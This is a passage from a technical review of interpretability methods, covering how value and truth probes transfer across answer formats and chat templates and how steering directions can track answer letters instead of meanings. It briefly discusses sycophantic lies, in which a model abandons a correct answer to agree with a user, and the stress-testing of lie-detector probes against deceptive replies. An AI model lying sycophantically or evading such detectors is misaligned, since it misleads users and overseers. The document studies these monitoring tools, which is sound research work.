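A similar experiment could test a probe for a model's own preferences. Each item, such as family, friends or fame, would appear as a multiple-choice question, a rating, a choice between two items and a free-text question, so neither the topic nor the source could reveal the label. The tester would fit the probe to three formats, score held-out items in the fourth, and repeat with each format left out in turn. The nearest existing test is Zhang and colleagues' transfer from abstract descriptions to events and decisions, but it varies the type of text and not the answer format.

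Labelling is harder here than in Devbunova's experiment, because a model's preference may change with the format, while a request from ShareGPT still comes from ShareGPT after reformatting. If "family" gets the same label in every format, the fitting penalises any direction whose score changes between formats, even if the preference really changed. If the labels come from the model's answers in each format, the probe can follow real changes, but response biases such as a tendency to agree also affect the labels. A cautious tester could fit the probe only to items that get the same label either way, then see how it scores the others.

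### How an instruction changes a truth direction

Formats also differ in what they ask the model to do. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined how this affects truth probes, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. One prompt was a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Another put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They fitted a probe to the last token of each prompt. For simple statements about cities, the two probes' truth directions were nearly orthogonal. Directions fitted under differently worded instructions, such as one asking whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE, were closely aligned with each other.

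The cue to reply seems to affect the direction at least as much as the question does, which complicates the obvious explanation that the question makes the model judge the statement. When Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but dropped "Answer:", the direction was close to that of the bare statement. Changing the colon after "Answer" to a full stop made almost no difference. A meaningless opening ("Green table running bright.") followed by the statement and "Answer:" also moved the direction away from that of the bare statement, though less than a real instruction did. Perhaps a probe on the bare statement detects truth as a property of the text, while a probe after "Answer:" detects the reply the model is about to give. This is a guess, because Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' replies.

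David and Fomin used a similar effect to improve transfer. They ended each prompt with a short instruction to classify the message, and fitted probes for malicious requests at the last token. On datasets not used to fit the probes, this raised average AUROC by almost 4 points in Llama and about 3 in Gemma, but by less than 1 in Qwen. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming the real classes, "malicious" and "benign". The clearest result was in Gemma, where AUROC on a left-out source rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

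Ending every format with the same question might therefore make a value probe's scores more comparable. But the probe would then measure the model's state when given that question, which may differ from its state in ordinary use.

### Why cosine similarity and transfer can disagree

As the toy example with two-entry activations showed, probes with a low cosine similarity can still rank items identically. Poulis and colleagues found that cosine similarity did not reliably indicate transfer in real models either. On simple city statements, the plain and instructed directions were nearly orthogonal, yet the plain probe's performance on instructed prompts dropped sharply only at certain layers. On statements that required counting cities, the directions were more similar in the last layers, but the plain probe transferred poorly throughout.

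Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that ordinary cosine similarity was near zero both for a pair of truth probes with a transfer AUROC of 0.99 and for a pair with 0.60. Across all their pairs, ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.56, compared with 0.98 for the covariance-weighted version described earlier.

This weakens part of the case in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) that models have no universal truth direction. That case rests partly on the finding that most of the study's probes had cosines below 0.5 with each other and put weight on almost completely different entries of the activation. But the fitting method set most weights to zero. When several entries carry the same information, such a method tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can use different entries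 even if they detect much the same thing. The probes' failure to transfer between tasks is better evidence against a universal direction.

Transfer scores can also mislead, because they can fall for reasons other than a changed direction. Poulis and colleagues found that instructions sometimes lowered the best score even for probes fitted to the instructed prompts, so comparing against a refitted probe is as useful here as in tests of rewording.

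### Transfer to a minimal prompt

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fitted probes in six models to trivia questions in a standard multiple-choice format. They then tested the frozen probes on a shorter prompt containing only the question, the options and "Answer:". Probes for the correct option lost 11.1 AUROC points on average. Probes for the option the model itself chose were much more stable, with most changes within a few points.

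A probe for preferences resembles the second kind, but its stable AUROC shows only that it tracks the model's answers. If the minimal prompt makes a model switch from B to C, an accurate probe for the model's choice has to switch as well, so its reading of the same question can change with the prompt. A value probe that only detected the upcoming answer could therefore pass this test and still be as unstable as a questionnaire.

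Bakker and Louizos also tried probes that use an activation's angles to 300 reference examples instead of the activation itself. With the minimal prompt, the AUROC of these probes fell by 8.1 points in the model they were fitted to, but changed by only 1.1 points when they were transferred to a different model, with the source model chosen by validation. The transferred probes scored about 4 points lower than the others before the prompt change and higher after it. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that probes used in the model they were fitted to may rely on cues that help only with that model and prompt, but they tested only one family of prompt changes.

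### From multiple choice to free text

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, provide evidence from an intervention on the larger step from multiple choice to free text. They fitted a knowledge probe for the correct option and a prediction probe for the option the model would pick. On TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe in Qwen2.5-7B was right 80.1 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for the model's own answers.

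Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the activation that brings the prediction probe's scores into line with the knowledge probe's:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

where the columns of W are the prediction probe's weights, one column per option, and k and p are the two probes' scores for the options. Park and colleagues then removed the options from the prompts and applied the same correction while the model wrote free answers, which GPT-4o-mini graded.

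| Benchmark | Accuracy without KAPPA (%) | Accuracy with KAPPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 41.7 | 44.2 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 91.6 | 90.7 |

The gain of 2.5 points on TruthfulQA is slightly larger than the 1.8 points that the same one-layer version gained on multiple choice. This suggests that the correction affects more than the choice of an answer symbol. Still, only one of three benchmarks improved noticeably, in a single model. A comparison with random changes of the same size would make the result more convincing.

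The experiment also does not show that a probe's reading transfers between formats. Each score in k belongs to a numbered option, but a free-text prompt has no options, so it is unclear what the knowledge probe's scores mean there. A value probe with one score per item, such as "family", would avoid this problem because the item exists in both formats.

### When a shared direction exists but transfer fails

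Ying and colleagues argue that when a value probe fitted to multiple choice fails on free text, the model may still represent the value the same way in both formats. They fitted truth probes to activations of Llama-3.3-70B in several domains. Probes for any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. Almost all of them failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A single probe fitted to all the domains together did well on every one, including sycophantic lies, which shows that there was a direction that worked in every domain and that fitting to one domain had not found it.

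This is a good argument against treating failed transfer as proof that no shared direction exists, but it does not settle whether the joint probe found a direction the model already had or combined separate ones. Suppose true and false statements have activations a and −a in one domain, and b and −b in another, with a and b perpendicular. The two domains share nothing, but a probe with w = a + b scores the four cases |a|², −|a|², |b|² and −|b|², and classifies them all correctly. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such combinations.

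Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific ones. In steering experiments on a smaller Llama model, most domain-specific directions made correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones, while the general direction made them slightly less likely. The effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions fitted to facts over one that must also cover sycophancy.

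Testing on domains left out of the fitting provides better evidence. A probe fitted to one of the five kinds of truth works on the others, so by this test they share a direction. Sycophantic lying has much less in common with them. Probes fitted to the other kinds of truth scored only 0.62 on it in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, and 0.74 in the version without chat training. The joint probe's success on sycophantic lies therefore probably depends heavily on having such lies in its fitting set. Broader fitting can also produce real generalisation. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which probes fitted to one dataset lost about 25 per cent accuracy on new data, while probes fitted to more than 40 datasets held up well on new tasks.

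Devbunova's paired probe has the same ambiguity, because it succeeded on the four cells it was fitted to. If a value probe fails to transfer from multiple choice to free text, two more probes would help identify the cause.

| Probe refitted to free text | Probe fitted to several other formats, tested on free text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The value is not linearly detectable at this layer and token in free text |
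| Works | Fails | The formats use different directions, or the fitting set had too few formats |
| Works | Works | A shared direction exists, and the original probe missed it |

If the refitted probe works and the multi-format probe fails, adding free-text examples to the fitting set will probably produce a joint probe that works on both free text and the earlier formats. That probe could be useful for the formats it was fitted on, but its success would not be evidence that the model represents the value in the same way across formats. The tester should expect it to fail on the next new format.

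## Interventions tested after the answer options are relabelled

A probe that transfers well may still detect something the model never uses, and its accuracy cannot show whether the model uses it, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes. Steering tests this more directly because it shows whether a direction can change the model's answers.

The features a probe relies on can be quite different from those that drive the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe direction and, separately, by influence on the choice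 between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6 per cent. Some of this gap comes from the selection method, because they chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer.

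An intervention can also change a model's answers without changing its truthfulness. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues explain this as a loss of evidence for truth, but removing a direction that only favoured the word "True" would have the same result.

### A direction built with fixed letters

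In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities for social judgements. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for an engineer and expected for a chef. Each prompt described a situation, listed the options as A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected, and ended with "Answer:".

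Gao and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, about three quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged the differences between matched situations:

v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

For the contrast from taboo to expected, h₊ comes from situations like the chef's and h₋ from situations like the engineer's. The direction v is calculated in the same way as a difference-of-means probe. The researchers built a direction for each of the three pairs of labels in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered the models by adding 0.8v at the same layer and token position in new prompts.

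Such a direction can easily contain information about the answer letter as well as a social judgement. At "Answer:", a model that judges correctly is about to write C for the chef and A for the engineer, so subtracting one activation from the other also captures the difference between the upcoming letters.

### One item under a new mapping

To find out which of these the direction controls, Gao and colleagues froze it and reassigned the labels. Suppose the item is the engineer cooking on the boat, and the options are now A = expected, B = taboo and C = normal. Let Δ(A) be the change that steering causes in the log-probability of the answer "A", and likewise for B and C. For the taboo-to-expected direction, the two effects are:

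semantic-label effect = Δ(A) − Δ(B)

extraction-index effect = Δ(C) − Δ(A)

The semantic-label effect compares the letters that mean "expected" and "taboo" now. The extraction-index effect compares the letters that had those meanings when the direction was built. Under the original mapping both are Δ(C) − Δ(A), so a test that keeps the original letters cannot tell them apart. Invented numbers show how they separate under the new mapping:

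| What steering acts on | Δ(A), expected | Δ(B), taboo | Δ(C), normal | Semantic-label effect | Extraction-index effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | −2 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Meanings only | +2 | −2 | 0 | +4 | −2 |

If steering acts only on letters, the semantic-label effect is negative, because "expected" now belongs to the letter that the direction pushes down.

### Results for all six mappings

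These are the averages over the four models and three contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length:

| Meanings of A, B, C | Extraction-index effect | Semantic-label effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
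| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

An effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target letter over the source letter about a hundredfold, but it does not appear to show control over the judgement. After the rotation in the second row, steering towards a label made that label slightly less likely relative to its rival, while the odds between the old letters still shifted strongly in the original direction.

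The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the original gain came from meaning. Each label is paired with each letter equally often across the six mappings, so steering that affected only letters would average zero in the semantic column, and steering that affected only meanings would average zero in the index column. The averages are 1.0 for the semantic-label effect and 3.6 for the extraction-index effect. Their sum, 4.6, is almost exactly the gain under the original mapping, so steering behaved much like the sum of two separate effects. The letters accounted for nearly four fifths of the gain.

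The models might have failed to follow the new mappings. Even without steering, their accuracy averaged only 47 to 51 per cent, where guessing gives 33. But accuracy stayed above chance under every mapping, and the extraction-index effect was still the larger one on the 309 pairs that models had answered correctly under all six mappings.

A different steering method, which edits selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens), gave the same ordering in three models. Gao and colleagues excluded the fourth, Llama, because steering failed to raise the target label even under the original mapping. A probe on one of Llama's heads had still reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, so this is another case where a probe could read the information but steering did not control the answer.

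Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a similar problem in logical reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B answered "entailment" to every contradiction in their test. A steering direction appeared to fix this completely when they applied it only to contradictions, but when they applied it to valid inferences, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent because the model now called many of them contradictions. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the label's score gave the same accuracy as steering. Applying the direction to items the model already gets right would also work as a test for values, wherever researchers can name answers that should not change.

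### Separating the symbol from its row

In the six mappings above, A always came first and C last, so the direction might have favoured the last row rather than the letter C. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six mappings with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six row orders, for 108 conditions. X and 1 correspond to A, Y and 2 to B, and Z and 3 to C.

In one condition, X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the rows appear in the order Z, X, Y. For the taboo-to-expected direction, meaning predicts a rise in X relative to Y, symbol index predicts a rise in Z relative to X, and row position predicts a rise in Y relative to Z. These are the average effects:

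| Model | Meaning | Symbol index | Row position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The symbol had a larger effect than row position in every model, although row position had a sizeable effect in Qwen. Qwen was also the only model in which meaning had the largest effect, which the averages over the four models don't show.

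There is modest evidence that the "index" is something abstract, such as "the third symbol in a series". In Mistral, the index effect fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits, and it also fell in the other three models. Much of the effect therefore depends on the particular letters used to build the direction. Gao and colleagues say they have not shown that the model represents an abstract index.

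### Later layers and a small component

The effect of steering depends on the layer. Gao and colleagues rebuilt the directions at four depths, scaled them to equal length, and measured how steering changed the difference in probability between two options. Halfway through the layers, the average semantic-label effect under the five new mappings was 0.126, about twice the extraction-index effect of 0.065. Three quarters of the way through, the semantic-label effect was −0.021 and the extraction-index effect was 0.215.

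Under the original mapping, however, the later direction had the larger gain, 0.305 compared with 0.238 for the direction from halfway through the model. A researcher who chose the layer by this score would have picked the direction that mainly affects which letter the model chooses. The change came earlier in Llama and Mistral than in Qwen and Gemma, so no single depth is safe for every model.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the direction that moves the letters. For a pair of letters a and b with raw scores z(a) and z(b), they computed the gradient

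g = ∇ₕ [z(a) − z(b)]

which is the direction in activation space that most quickly raises a's score relative to b's. They collected such gradients from many training prompts and found the 4 to 16 dimensions that captured most of them. Finally, they split each steering direction into the part inside this small subspace and the part outside it. The inside part had 15.4 per cent of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of the extraction-index effect. The outside part, with 84.6 per cent of the squared length, kept 1.0 per cent.

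Some of this follows from the method, since Gao and colleagues chose the subspace for its influence on the letters. The result still shows that most of a steering direction can be irrelevant to its measured success. The other 84.6 per cent may still contain social judgement, because every answer in this test was a letter and a component with little influence on letters could hardly have affected the score.

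### Datasets and models that favour meaning

The result was reversed on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that labels actions as bad, ok or good. The average semantic-label effect was larger than the extraction-index effect under all five new mappings. Gao and colleagues changed several other things in this test, including the steering strength and how they paired examples, so the dataset may not be the cause. They also used earlier layers in three of the four models, close to the depth at which meaning had the larger effect on NormBank. Layer choice could explain much of the reversal, but they did not test this.

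In MNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Under every new mapping, the extraction-index effect was larger than the semantic-label effect in Gemma, Llama and Mistral, but smaller in Qwen. Accuracy on the task does not fully explain this difference. Qwen was usually the most accurate model, but Gemma had the strongest tendency to follow the old letters despite being more accurate than Llama and Mistral.

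### The extraction point for a value direction

The same problem could affect a value probe fitted just before a multiple-choice answer. Suppose that in the fitting set, A always means "very important" and D always means "not at all important". A probe at the final token could predict the model's answers almost perfectly by detecting which letter comes next. If someone then reversed the labels, the probe might rank the items backwards.

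In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) fitted probes for the chosen option in school science questions at several tokens in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, then shuffled the option letters without refitting the probes. At the line break after the last option, probes in the middle layers still identified the position of the winning option but no longer its letter. Near the answer, probes in late layers identified the new letter but no longer the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and attach a letter to it later.

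Gao and colleagues tried to avoid the option letters by extracting the direction from activations at the end of the situation, before the question and options appear. The extraction-index effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004, but the semantic-label effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and the total change in the answers shrank by 91.5 per cent. The new direction avoided the letters mainly because it had little effect on the answers. Making it longer did not help, and neither did adding it at the token it came from. A probe might still find useful information at the end of the situation, but the model has not yet been asked to judge anything at that point.

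*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the last token is an attractive source of steering directions. The researchers compared sources of directions for styles, topics, refusals and nonsense answers. Directions from the last token before a reply succeeded 47.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 20 per cent for directions from finished answers alone. They conclude that the best activations come from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. This is a drawback in multiple-choice prompts, where the model is about to produce a letter.

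Ye and colleagues improved their directions by subtracting the activation for the same final question without the instruction that produces the behaviour. This removes what the two prompts share, but it would probably not remove the answer letter from a multiple-choice direction, because the model is about to answer each prompt with a different letter.

The line break after the last option is a possible compromise for probes, since the model has read the options but has not yet prepared an answer letter. However, a probe there may learn the position of the winning option, so the order of the options has to vary too. Wong and colleagues also found that changing the activations at this token along their probe's directions hardly affected the answer, so a good probe there may not provide a good steering direction.

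### Balancing the mappings

A more promising remedy is to keep the late extraction point and vary what each letter means. Gao and colleagues built a direction under each of the six mappings, averaged them and restored the original length. They then repeated the 108-condition test. This table gives the extraction-index effect minus the semantic-label effect, so negative numbers favour meaning:

| Model | Original direction | Balanced direction |
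|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

Balancing helped in every model, though Mistral still followed the old letters slightly more than the meanings. It reduced the gain under the original mapping from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected". The balanced direction would therefore have looked like a failure if only the original format had been tested. It was built using all the mappings in the 108-condition test, so the answers in words are the better evidence that it generalises.

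Earlier studies have taken this precaution. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) took its directions from the answer-letter token but randomised which letter was the positive answer. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) built directions for cultural values from the text of opposing options, without letters, and randomised the letters when scoring the model. Gilg and colleagues ran every pair of tasks in both orders when steering with their preference direction.

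Scoring needs the same care as extraction. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered models towards twelve Chinese social values and measured support as the probability of choosing option A, which upheld the value. If option A always upholds the value, steering that only makes the model favour the letter A also counts as support. Their other measure, agreement on a five-point scale, avoids this problem. It also rose, but the rise could reflect a shift towards high numbers.

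Balancing the answer letters does not remove every confound. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged over different presentations of the options and still found that a direction built to favour correct answers could favour wrong ones. In Gemma-3-4B, it strengthened whichever answer the model was already more likely to give. A direction for security might likewise only strengthen the model's existing choice, which would look like support for security wherever the model already chose it. A tester could check this by steering on questions where the model initially chooses adventure.

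### Testing on free text

Open-ended answers have no option letters to relabel. Gao and colleagues used them to test published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama-2 models, but not their NormBank directions. Three judge models rated 918 answers from 0 to 10, and their ratings correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180.

| Direction | Multiple-choice score | Change in free-text rating |
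|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Rose in both models | +1.60 |
| Refusal | Rose in both models | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | Did not rise | +1.11 |

The multiple-choice results were therefore misleading for two of the three behaviours. The averages also hide differences between the models, because the hallucination effect came mostly from the 13-billion-parameter model and the sycophancy effect mostly from the smaller one.

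Swapping A and B barely changed the refusal direction's effect on multiple-choice answers, so it was not simply pushing the models towards one letter. Yet it did not make the models refuse more in open answers, and a value direction that passes the relabelling test could fail in the same way. For NormBank, a direct test would be to add the balanced direction while a model writes a reaction to the engineer cooking on the boat. Judges who do not know about the steering would then rate how acceptable the reaction makes the cooking seem.

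## Comparisons with and without the chat template

Removing the chat template doesn't change a question's wording, but it removes the special tokens and role names around it, along with any marker token at which a probe was fitted. It may also remove a system message, even if the tester never wrote one, because some templates insert a default. In models that can reason before replying, it may also remove an empty reasoning block, which marks the reasoning as already finished.

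### Changing one element at a time

Any of these changes could shift a value score, so a careful test makes them separately. For "How important is family in your life?", the steps might be:

| Version | Change from the version above | Probe applied at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare question | Question mark |
| 2 | Closing marker added after the question | Closing marker |
| 3 | Opening marker and "user" added before the question | Closing marker |
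| 4 | System message added at the start | Closing marker |
| 5 | Opening marker and "assistant" added at the end | Last token |
| 6 | Empty reasoning block added at the end | Last token |

Text added after the question cannot change the activation at the question mark. A difference between versions 1 and 2 therefore comes only from the choice of token, while a difference between versions 2 and 3 comes from the opening markup. Replacing "user" with "assistant" in version 3 would show whether the role matters or only the presence of markup.

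Templates can differ even within one model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) used four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. With reasoning switched off, the templates of the two larger models add an empty reasoning block, and those of the two smaller models don't. The last token before the reply is therefore the marker that closes the block in the larger models and a line break in the smaller ones. If a probe applied there were more stable in the larger models, the cause could be either size or template. Tabacof and Joglekar kept each model's own template because another model's template would start the reply with a pattern the model hadn't seen in training. Applying the probe at the end of the user's message, as Gilg and colleagues do, avoids this particular problem because the reasoning block comes later.

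Counting tokens back from the end of the prompt is unreliable for the same reason. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the markup that opens the assistant's turn is longer in Llama than in Gemma, so the third token from the end is a different kind of token in each model.

### Turn tokens in base models

Choosing which token to probe is harder when the comparison includes a base model, which has had no chat training. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a blog post on preference probes, reported that layer 31 of 62 worked best in both the chat-trained model and its base version. A reader asked whether it was fair to use an end-of-turn token in the base model, which had presumably not been trained on it. The author first replied that the probe used the token that opens the model's turn, then corrected this to say that in base models it used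 the last ordinary token of the prompt. The two probes therefore differed in token position as well as in the model's training.

The author planned to try averaging over the whole prompt, which would treat both models alike, but noted that chat training might also teach a model to gather information at the boundaries between turns. A probe could then work better after chat training even if the training had not changed the model's preferences.

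The reader's assumption may also be too strong, because base models can have learned something about chat markup. Another post, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, steered the base version of Qwen3-4B towards assistant behaviour. On a simplified test, the steered model came close to the chat-trained one, although it often failed to end its messages with the proper token. This suggests that this one base model had partly learned the format. A tester could apply the probe to the base model at a turn marker and at the last ordinary token, and report both results.

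### Token position and formatting in a lie detector

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) varies the token and the formatting separately for a truth probe in Llama-3.3-70B. The original probe learned from bare statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", at their final token. A second used the end-of-turn marker instead. A third also used the marker, but with each statement placed in a chat as the assistant's reply to "Please state a fact."

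They tested the probes on correct replies from the ordinary assistant and false replies from characters such as a flat-earther. In one test each reply followed its own prompt, and in another both followed the character's prompt. Three further tests made the false answer more likely, matched it to a character's private belief, or made it the only answer that obeyed a formatting instruction. These are the AUROC values:

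| Test | Bare text, final token | Bare text, end-of-turn token | Chat format, end-of-turn token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompts | 0.628 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Character's prompt | 0.607 | 0.898 | 0.885 |
| False answer likelier | 0.982 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| False answer believed by the character | 0.621 | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| False answer obeys the instruction | 0.070 | 0.164 | 0.105 |

Moving the probe to the end-of-turn token accounts for the whole improvement on the role-played replies. The chat format helped only when the false answer was more likely or matched the character's belief, although Von Klinski and colleagues describe it as a further improvement. On the role-played replies, a probe fitted to bare text did as well on chats as one fitted to chats. In this model, the template hardly hindered transfer once the token position matched.

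The recipe did not transfer to other models. On replies with their own prompts, making both changes lowered the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.735 in Gemma 3 27B and raised it only from 0.625 to 0.672 in Gemma 4 31B. When both replies followed the character's prompt, Gemma 4's score fell from 0.626 to 0.215. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test the two changes separately in the Gemma models, so either could be the cause.

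### Self-description with the template on and off

The most direct comparison of the same models with and without a template concerns how they talk about themselves. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The base models received plain text, and the tuned models received the same prompts both as plain text and inside their templates. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or a claim of experience, such as "I feel". Its judgements about disclaimers matched a person's on all 87 replies checked by hand.

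These are the averages for prompts that invite a model to discuss itself:

| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Replies claiming experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

The chat template raised disclaimers and lowered claims of experience in all eight tuned models. Some of the rise in disclaimers may come from more frequent self-reference, since the disclaimer rate and the self-reference score both rose by about half, but this cannot explain why claims of experience nearly vanished.

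The rate of experience claims in plain text was 15 per cent, so removing the template does not just take a tuned model part of the way back to its base version. That would have put the rate between 1 and 5.5 per cent. Some of these claims read like creative writing. When asked without its template what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B answered, "A ceaseless river of data flowing through me". Maczan did not test base models with a template, which would have shown what the markup does before chat training gives it a meaning.

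Maczan also averaged the activations from a middle layer in each condition and drew a line from the base model's average to the templated model's. Across the eight pairs, the untemplated model's average lay a mean of 38 per cent of the way along this line. This figure does not measure how far a point lies to the side of the line. If the base average were (0, 0) and the templated one (10, 0), a point at (3.8, 20) would also be 38 per cent of the way along, yet far from both averages. The line also reflects every difference between the two conditions, so Maczan treats the result only as supporting evidence.

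Steering gives stronger evidence. In three models, Maczan built a difference-of-means direction for disclaimers and added it at every generated token. These are the disclaimer rates:

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

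Adding the disclaimer direction restored the templated disclaimer rate, and in Qwen exceeded it. A random direction of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's rate by 25 percentage points. When Maczan subtracted the disclaimer direction itself, Qwen's rate fell by only 10 points, so that result is weak evidence. The addition result for Qwen is stronger evidence, because the random direction lowered the rate and the disclaimer direction raised it.

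Maczan concludes that the template acts inside the model like the addition of a fixed vector. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a vector can reproduce one effect of the template. Subtracting the disclaimer direction mostly left claims of experience unchanged, so this vector does not explain the template's other effect, on those claims. A direct test would compare the direction with the difference between templated and untemplated activations, on the same prompts and at matching tokens.

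Disclaimers could easily interfere with a value probe, although none of the above measures values. When a model is asked through the chat template how important family is in its life, it may be about to reply that it is an AI and has no family. A probe applied just before the reply could give family a low score because a disclaimer is coming. Scoring the same activations along a disclaimer direction would show whether the two scores are correlated.

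### Measurement error or a different character

If a value score changes when a tester removes the chat template, the change may be a measurement error, because the markup may have shifted the activations in a way unrelated to the value. On the persona account of values, the model may instead be producing a different character with its own values. This second reading fits the view that a model learns many personas from its original training text and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) builds on this view.

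#### Recentring the scores

A cheap first check is to subtract each template's average score, the same correction as for a change of answer format. In this invented example, the average falls by 1.5 in both untemplated cases:

| Item | With template | Without template, case A | Without template, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Family | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Adventure | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

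After recentring, the scores in case A match the templated scores exactly, as they would if the markup had added a fixed shift. The scores in case B are −1, 0 and 1, the reverse of the templated scores. A new character would be more likely to change the order of the items, but case B could also arise if the probe direction no longer worked without the template.

The tester can estimate the shift from neutral text, such as descriptions of the weather, with and without the template, to avoid also removing a genuine change in every item. If the score for neutral text also drops by about 1.5, the markup is probably responsible. If it doesn't change, the drop is specific to the value items and should be investigated further.

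Any cutoff between "favoured" and "not favoured" needs the same care. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on base models, then tested them on a chat-tuned model and a distilled reasoning model derived from those base models. The probes' AUC (the same measure as AUROC) stayed similar even though the relevant direction rotated by up to 35 degrees, but a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

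#### Choices, refitted probes and other traits

If the order of the scores changes, the tester would next check whether the model's choices change too. If they don't, the probe is probably at fault, as with a change of answer format. Without the template, the model may continue the question instead of answering it, so the tester would have to compare the probabilities of the possible answers, with their order and labels balanced.

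Refitting the probe for each template can itself create a difference between templates. Jayabahu had Llama-3.1-8B report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, under differently worded system prompts. Truth probes refitted on the ally conversations for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival conversations, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the prompt with the lowest refitted score, both probes classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. With an ally, the true answer is also the answer the model should give, so a probe fitted on those conversations could detect either one. On a related task, some of Jayabahu's frozen probes failed where refitted ones succeeded, so a template comparison should report both.

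Even if choices and scores change together, a tester still needs evidence from other traits to claim that the character has changed. This evidence could include persona vectors, the model's disclaimers and its claims of experience.

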